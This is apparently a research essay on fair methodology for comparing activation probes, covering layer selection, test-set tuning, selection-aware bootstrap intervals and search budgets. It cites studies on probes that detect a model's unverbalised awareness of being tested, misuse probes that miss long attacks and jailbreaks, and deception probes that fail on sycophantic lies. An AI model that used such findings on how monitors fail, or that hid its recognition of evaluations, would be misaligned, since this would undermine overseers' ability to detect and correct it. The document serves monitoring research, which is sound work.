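In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) kept layer selection and testing further apart. They trained a language model to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised that someone was testing it, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign served as the label for testing probes that read earlier activations. They built the probes on the original model, before this training. To choose each probe's layer, they used held-out prompts from eight benchmarks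 that played no part in the final test, and measured how well the probe predicted whether the original model's reasoning would mention a test, as labelled by a second language model. They kept these layers fixed for the final test.

They also applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions. This is a better control than one random direction at a fixed layer, because choosing the best of 64 layers can make even a meaningless direction look useful.

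The strongest probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four test benchmarks, scoring 0.850 and 0.794 on two of them and close to 0.5 on the others. Both the probe and its position in the text were chosen by test results, from ten probes and eleven positions. This choice favors the probe, so it biases the result against Donnelly and colleagues' conclusion that no method is reliable. Freezing the layers does not have that effect, because some other layer might have predicted the sign well. The result is therefore stronger evidence about monitors that a developer could build without such labels than about what the activations contain.

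The same study includes a case of unequal selection. An Activation Oracle (unrelated to an oracle baseline) is a copy of a model that has been trained to answer questions about activations. Its best combination of question and layer, picked on the test benchmarks, had a median AUROC of 0.632. The same combination scored 0.362 without this training, an apparent gain of 0.270. When Donnelly and colleagues instead picked the best of the same 18 combinations for the version without the training, it scored 0.580, and the gain shrank to 0.052.

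### Validation data that differ on purpose

For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues made the validation data different from the test data so that nobody could fit the alarm threshold to the test distribution. The validation set held short attacks, along with harmless prompts unrelated to coding. The test set's harmless prompts were about coding, and it also had long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

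The validation set contained no long prompts, so validation results did not reveal the worst failures. With thresholds chosen on validation data, the plain linear probe missed 99% of long attacks and the standard attention probe missed 88%. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%.

For each design, Kramár and colleagues kept one of 100 seeds for its low validation loss, but the best of the 100 on the test data often scored much better there. Part of that difference must be the luck of picking the best of 100 test scores, and part may come from validation data that rank the seeds wrongly. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the chosen seed's performance closer to that of the best one.

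They repeated this selection when comparing designs. In each draw, they resampled the trained seeds, kept the one with the lowest validation loss for each design, and compared the test losses. The probe they favoured beat the standard attention probe in more than 99.6% of the draws. This is a sound way to include seed selection in the result, but the figure accounts only for chance variation across seeds, not across test prompts.

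Test results did influence other decisions. The team chose its "selected probe" after comparing designs on the test data, though it rejected a design with a slightly lower error (2.50% against 2.64%) because the error bars were much wider. It had also designed the new probes to fix the attention probe's trouble with long prompts. That is sensible engineering, but results on the long test prompts no longer show how well these designs would perform under a shift that nobody had foreseen.

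### Tuning data that reappear as results

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each pairing of six training datasets with 80 layers. For each training set, they kept the layer with the highest AUROC on one dataset, a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset about telling testing from deployment. They reported those same AUROCs, which ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, as results. The probe with the highest AUROC was trained on data from the same source.

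They picked a different probe for their later experiments after seeing how well all six transferred to other datasets. It scored 0.816 on the selection dataset, against 0.517 for a random direction at the same layer and 0.598 for a count of special characters. If all 80 layers were equally good and each score had independent noise of 0.02, picking the best would add about 0.05, far less than the 0.218 lead over the character count. But random directions can differ from one another by more than sampling noise, so they should also have picked the best of 80 layers for the random control.

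Nguyen and colleagues then examined four deception datasets, which are more independent because they were not used to choose the layer. The probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each dataset as tests. But the threshold, like the layer, came from the selection dataset, so these percentages could change considerably if probe scores tend to be higher or lower on other kinds of text.

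Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tuned their probes directly for transfer between types of statement. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), then trained probes on one type and tested them on another. They chose the layer, the kind of classifier, the tokens and the penalty by average AUROC across types. The paper's main figure reports transfer between the same five types, so the reported results use the tuning data.

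Selection probably inflated the scores only slightly, because each type has at least about 1,200 statements and a single configuration was chosen for its average over many pairs. The tests on other kinds of lying give a fairer estimate because they were not used for tuning. In those tests, the probes largely failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55).

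A negative result like this one may arise because settings tuned for the five types are poor for sycophancy. Ying and colleagues plot the transfer at every layer they examined, which guards against an unlucky choice of layer. The choice of penalty can also change a result. They report that training a model to be a chat assistant moves sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods in its activations, but in the two Qwen models this appeared only with a penalty of 1, not with the 0.0001 that their tuning had selected.

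### Should methods get labels from the target?

One view is that a small labelled sample from the target is a fair resource if every method gets it. A developer deploying a probe can often label a few dozen real conversations, and a comparison that forbids this may favour a method nobody would choose in practice. In the example with two layers, 16 positive and 16 negative target examples would give each AUROC a standard error of about 0.07. Even if the two errors were independent, using this sample to choose a layer would pick the better one 72% of the time and cut the average loss from 0.060 to 0.017. With 1,280 candidates, 32 examples would be far too few to find the best one but could still reveal a very bad choice.

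Researchers can also train on such a sample. McKenzie and colleagues found that just 32 target examples improved their probes, and that with enough examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. They did not give the fine-tuned language models the same examples, which they list as a limitation. The experiment is good evidence that target labels help probes, but not that probes use them better than fine-tuned models would.

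Methods with equal access to the oracle can benefit from it unequally. On Colored MNIST, the oracle added 18.4 points to IRM and 6.5 to plain training. That difference is a real advantage of IRM only if developers will have target labels.

The opposing view is that any use of target data hides how a deployed monitor would fail. This is most convincing for misuse, where the most important attacks may not exist yet. If the Gemini validation set had included long attacks, the team could have rejected the plain linear probe before testing. That would have been useful, but the test would then have been a weaker measure of how well selection works when the prompts are of an unfamiliar kind.

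Choosing baselines or settings on some target examples and scoring on others does not inflate the score, provided the two sets are independent. The score then describes a monitor whose developer had labels for some of the target data. It is misleading only when a paper presents it as performance on an unfamiliar kind of data, or when one method had the labels and the other did not. The high-stakes study has development data for four of its test datasets and none for the other two, but its headline AUROC averages all six.

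## How to run and report a fair comparison

Whether a comparison should use labels from the target data depends on the claim, and so do most of the other choices. The claim therefore comes first in this procedure:

1. Write down the claim. To argue that developers should switch to the new probe, compare validation-selected scores. To argue that no configuration of the old probe could match it, add the baseline's oracle score. To argue that the new probe adds nothing, add the new probe's own oracle score.
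2. List the configurations of every method before training any of them, along with a rule for extending a grid if the winner sits at its edge.
3. Give every method the same search budget, or report the difference.
4. Select a configuration for every method on the same validation data, with the same metric.
5. Score the test set once, when every choice is final.
6. Put an interval on the difference between the methods, repeating the selection step in every resample.

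Step 5 allows oracle scores. The experimenter can run all the configurations on the test set in a single pass, as long as the results no longer influence any choice. Zhang and Zhao, who found that their own system made selections using test data, suggest tracing the test data through the code and counting how often a number computed from them affects a decision. They also recommend recording each candidate's validation and test scores, as they did in their corrected run. Recording both takes about one extra prediction per candidate.

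### Why an interval at the chosen layer is too narrow

Suppose a new probe scores 0.912 on 2,000 test conversations and a last-token logistic regression scores 0.871, both with configurations chosen on validation data. The usual paired bootstrap resamples the test conversations and scores the same two probes on each resample. If the gain of 0.041 has a standard error of 0.0064, the 95% interval runs from about +0.028 to +0.054.

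But the baseline has a second configuration with almost the same validation score, and that one scores 0.905 on the test set. A slightly different validation set could have picked it, and the gain would then have been 0.007. The interval ignores this possibility because it holds the baseline's configuration fixed. The experimenter can include it like this:

1. Save the score that every configuration gives to every validation and test example.
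2. Draw a new validation set from the old one, with replacement. Recompute all the validation AUROCs and pick a winner for each method.
3. Draw a new test set in the same way. Score both winners on it and subtract.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

If the second configuration wins in 40% of the resamples, the interval runs from about −0.003 to +0.052. It is twice as wide as before and now includes zero.

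The narrow interval describes these two trained probes, which is what a developer needs when deciding which of them to deploy. A paper that recommends a method makes a broader claim, so it needs the wide interval, which describes what might happen if someone tuned both methods again on similar data.

Even the wide interval leaves out uncertainty from the training data, because the probes are not retrained for each resample. Including it would require retraining every configuration on resampled training data and, with cross-validation, keeping all copies of an example in the same fold. The interval is also approximate, since this kind of bootstrap can be unreliable when the winning configuration changes abruptly. It does not work for oracle scores, because picking the best test score again in every resample adds more upward bias to a score that is already too high.

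Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) give the caveat about layers in *PRISM*, a recent study of tool use. They changed language models' activations to make harmful tool calls more or less likely. To decide where to intervene, they trained a probe at each of 32 or 34 layers and chose the layer with the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful and harmless responses that the probe gets right). They computed an interval for each layer from 10,000 resamples, and they warn that these intervals do not account for choosing the best of many layers. The intervals come from the same validation data used to choose the layer, so the chosen layer's interval is probably also centred too high.

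Bonás and colleagues resampled whole families of related scenarios, which is the right unit but can leave very little to resample. For one of their models, Qwen3.5-9B, only two of the 2,560 validation responses were harmful, and both came from one of the 11 families. A resample has a (10/11)¹¹, or about 35%, chance of missing that family, which leaves balanced accuracy undefined. Every other resample contains the same two harmful responses, so even a narrow interval would be weak evidence for the chosen layer.

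### A worked results table

The same invented experiment now has a second baseline. The search for each of the three methods covers 32 layers and 10 penalties. The new probe's search also covers three random seeds, so it has three times as many configurations as either baseline.

| Method | Configurations | Validation-selected AUROC | Oracle AUROC | New probe's gain, with 95% interval | Gain over oracle baseline |
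|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe | 960 | 0.912 | 0.916 | | |
| Mean-pooled logistic regression | 320 | 0.894 | 0.899 | +0.018 (+0.005 to +0.031) | +0.013 |
| Last-token logistic regression | 320 | 0.871 | 0.905 | +0.041 (−0.003 to +0.052) | +0.007 |

The intervals repeat the selection step. The last column gives the conservative comparison, the new probe's validation-selected score minus the baseline's oracle score.

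The smaller gain has stronger support. For mean pooling, a paper could write: "After tuning on the same validation data, the new probe scored 1.8 points higher (95% interval 0.5 to 3.1), and it also beat the best of the baseline's 320 configurations on the test data." For the last token, an accurate report would be: "The new probe scored 4.1 points higher, but most of this lead depends on which baseline configuration we select on the validation data, and the interval includes zero." An abstract that quoted only the 4.1 points would highlight the comparison with the baseline that was hardest to tune.

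Other results would support other sentences:

| Gain over validation-selected baseline | Gain over oracle baseline | What the paper can write |
|---|---|---|
| +0.020 (+0.008 to +0.032) | −0.004 | "The new probe works better after tuning on our validation data. The baseline may do as well with a better-chosen configuration." |
| +0.004 (−0.009 to +0.017) | −0.002 | "We could not tell which probe is better. A loss of 0.9 points and a gain of 1.7 are both compatible with our data." |
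| −0.015 (−0.027 to −0.003) | −0.020 | "The new probe does worse after tuning on our validation data." |

For the last of these, the paper could add that a better configuration would not have made the new probe beat the baseline, but only if the new probe's oracle score is also below the baseline's validation-selected score.

When a new probe is compared with several baselines, the intervals don't need to be widened if the claim is that it beats all of them, because every comparison has to succeed. They should be wider if one success out of many would be enough for a headline claim. Bonás and colleagues made 18 planned comparisons on their smaller models and widened the intervals accordingly. One intervention reduced harmful calls by 5.6 percentage points, with an unadjusted interval of 0.8 to 10.1, but the widened interval reached zero.

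### Performance as a function of search budget

Would the new probe still lead if it had tried only 320 configurations? *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge and colleagues, introduced a way to answer such questions without a new search. Suppose someone trains N randomly chosen configurations and sorts their validation scores from the lowest, v₁, to the highest, v_N. The expected best validation score from a search with only n tries is approximately

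E(n) = Σ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ], summed over i = 1 to N.

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n random draws. All n draws fall among the lowest i scores with probability (i/N)ⁿ, and all fall among the lowest i − 1 with probability ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Dodge and colleagues recommend plotting this value for every n up to N. The curves of two methods can cross, so the method that is better after ten tries may be worse after a hundred. Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to work out how much searching earlier researchers had done. In one case the baselines had too small a budget, and in another the researchers had apparently used about 18 days of GPU time without reporting it.

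Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the estimator is biased, tending to underestimate, and gives poor bootstrap intervals. The bias arises because the formula draws with replacement. Suppose four configurations have validation scores of 0.80, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.90. A search that tries all four will find the 0.90, but the formula gives an expected best of 0.886 because it allows repeated draws, which can leave out the best configuration.

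Drawing without replacement removes the bias. The weight of vᵢ then becomes

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two tries, this gives 0.877 in the example and the original formula gives 0.870. The difference is largest when n is close to N. The corrected formula suits probes well, since an experimenter who has trained a whole grid can compute the exact average over all smaller searches of that grid.

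Both versions, however, average the highest validation scores, which rise with n even if all the configurations are equally good. A fairer curve sorts the configurations by validation score but averages their test scores, using the same weights. It shows the expected test score of the configuration that scores highest on validation in a search of size n. If the new probe's curve were at 0.911 for 320 configurations, its larger budget would account for only 0.001 of its lead.

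The curves also depend on the search range. If the new probe had a sensible penalty range and the baseline had a needlessly wide one, the baseline would look bad at small budgets, so the paper should report the ranges too.

### What published norms require

No published checklist covers the whole procedure, but several cover parts of it.

| | REFORMS | EEG study | Orcetra audit | First Passage Attention |
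|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | justify them and describe their tuning | untrained network and simple signal features | – | tune each on a task it can solve |
| Selection | describe the method | on validation data, with all layers shown | no decisions based on test scores | freeze settings before the main runs |
| Search budget | describe the tuning | report what more tuning would add | report candidates tried and time used | 24 runs per method, with departures listed |
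| Uncertainty | report it and how it was calculated | state what the seeds vary | compare the margin with the noise | 15 seeds and a paired test |

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 questions developed by consensus among 19 researchers from several fields. It warns that a new method's benefits may be misleading if researchers did not select the baselines in the same way as the new method. The revised version, published in *Science Advances* in 2024, also has 32 questions, but its title uses "recommendations" instead of "reporting standards".

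The checklist is for science that uses a model's performance as evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues exclude research on new machine-learning methods from its scope. It therefore does not cover papers that propose a better probe, but it arguably covers papers that use a probe's score as evidence that a network represents truth or deception.

Jeon and colleagues recommend four practices based on their EEG experiments. Two of these are to select the layer on validation data and publish the full curve across layers, and to compare every result with an untrained copy of the network and with band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency bands. Band power beat all six models at recognising emotions, so without that baseline, all six would have seemed to have learned useful representations.

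For a language model, the counterpart of band power is a classifier that uses only the text. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, used one to test whether a model has already decided to join a conversation before it starts reasoning. Before the reasoning, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.664, only 0.033 above the 0.631 that word statistics alone reached. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. They chose the layer within the training folds.

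Jeon and colleagues' third practice is to report what changes between random seeds. If the data split is fixed, a logistic regression on a frozen network gives the same score every time, so five seeds would produce an error bar of zero. Their fourth is to treat results from one shared set of training settings as a lower limit on what each model can do. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each model, fine-tuned scores rose by 0.031 on average and by 0.148 in one case. They acknowledge that their released results break their own rule in two places by using layers selected on test data, and they cite those numbers only as upper bounds.

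Zhang and Zhao based their seven recommendations on their own mistakes. Several deal with computing time, which matters less for probes, but the number of candidates tried is just as important for probes. They also warn against counting tiny margins as wins. Their original comparison declared a tie only when two scores differed by less than a millionth.

Their rule that a single split with 6,000 test examples cannot resolve accuracy differences below roughly one point is too strict for probes. It is reasonable for two unrelated scores, but two probes tested on the same examples share much of their noise. If the probes disagree on 2% of the examples, the difference has a standard error of √(0.02/6,000), or 0.18 points, so a gap of half a point would be clear.

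*First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a search budget. It proposes a new attention mechanism and compares it with others by training small one-layer models. Liu declared the same 24-run search for every method on three groups of tasks. Most methods had three learning rates, two seeds and four values of one further setting. Methods without a further setting had twelve learning rates instead of three. Liu then froze the winning settings and recorded a hash of them, so that nobody could change them unnoticed after seeing the main results.

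The search did not go as declared, and Liu lists four departures:

- Extended grids, repairs and a second round of tuning for the new method pushed many searches above 24 runs.
- Some settings came from exploratory runs instead of the declared search.
- Some of the winning learning rates sat at the edge of a grid that Liu did not extend.
- One variant took over the new method's learning rate without a search of its own.

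Liu also reports the runs and GPU minutes actually used. On one group of tasks, the new method used 48 runs and 46 minutes, while standard attention with rotary position embeddings used 24 runs and 16 minutes.

This imbalance favours the new method, but it is very unlikely to have decided the result on those tasks. Liu proves that the competitors in the main comparison cannot solve them at the tested size, so better tuning would not have helped. The departures matter more on another group of tasks, where the new method succeeded on 13 of 15 seeds and a competitor, Selective Attention, succeeded on none. Selective Attention's settings for these tasks came from the exploratory runs. The proof rules out an exact fit but not a fit within the tolerance that Liu counted as success, so poor tuning could explain the failure. That explanation is less likely because Selective Attention solved an easier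 version on all 15 seeds with the same kind of tuning. Readers can judge the effect of the departures only because Liu published them.

None of these norms requires an interval that accounts for selection, so a paper could follow all of them and still report the narrower interval that ignores it.

### Is open test-tuning acceptable?

Textbooks forbid tuning on the test set because it amounts to training on the test data, but Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably compare test-tuned models with one another if the tuning is disclosed. They don't want to make test-tuning normal. In their experiments, rankings hardly changed when every model was selected on test data. They also point out that well-known image and language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, were already tuned and evaluated on the same labels, often because the official test labels are secret.

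The strict rule is right whenever someone will rely on the score itself. Knowing that other monitors' scores are also inflated doesn't help a developer who needs to know how many attacks a monitor will miss. The rule is also right when only one of the compared methods was selected on test data, as Fregonara and colleagues agree, and when the search covered many more options for one method than for the other.

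Tuning on test data can still produce a reliable ranking of probes if they all use the same test set and similar search budgets, and if their scores differ by clearly more than selection could add by luck. The argument for trusting such rankings assumes that true differences between methods are larger than differences due to the sample, but competing probes are often too close together for that. If the margin is one point and a paper discloses its test-tuning, readers learn that the bias exists but not which probe it favours.

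Researchers usually tune on the test set because labels are secret or training takes a lot of compute. Probe researchers have less excuse, since they generally have all the labels and can train another configuration in seconds. Even when labels are scarce, nested cross-validation is usually practical. Fregonara and colleagues' result is better used to interpret older papers whose methods nobody can now re-tune.

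### When the only published baseline score is test-selected

The best remedy is to rerun the baseline under the new protocol and report both the published and new scores. If the published score lies between the new run's validation-selected score and its oracle score (the best test score in the grid), test selection could explain why the published score is higher. If the published score is above the oracle score, selection within this grid cannot fully explain the difference. The published run may have used better settings or different data, or the new run may be a weak version of the method.

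Sometimes the baseline cannot be rerun because its code, model or training data are unavailable. The table should then report two scores for the new method, one selected on validation data and one selected on test data, with the search budget for each. If the published baseline score is known to be test-selected, the new method's test-selected score gives the more even comparison, provided the search budgets were similar. Its validation-selected score gives a more conservative comparison.

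When nobody knows how the original researchers chose their configuration, both scores are still useful. Suppose the published baseline has an AUROC of 0.900:

| New probe, validation-selected | New probe, test-selected | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.925 | 0.930 | better than the published score, however the baseline was selected |
| 0.896 | 0.907 | undecided, because the answer depends on the selection rule |
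| 0.870 | 0.875 | worse, even with the more generous rule |

In the last row, a much larger search for the baseline could still have contributed to its lead if its score was test-selected.

An experimenter who has only a published average for the baseline also can't compute a paired interval, because they can't see which examples the baseline got wrong. With 2,000 test conversations and AUROCs near 0.9, treating the two scores as independent gives an interval of about two points either way, compared with 1.3 for two fixed probes in the worked example. The first and last rows of the table still pass with this wider interval, but a one-point lead would not.

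Researchers can help others avoid this problem by publishing each configuration's score on each test example. Anyone could then apply a different selection rule or compute a paired interval against a new probe. For the 1,600 configurations in the worked example, the scores would take up about 13 megabytes.
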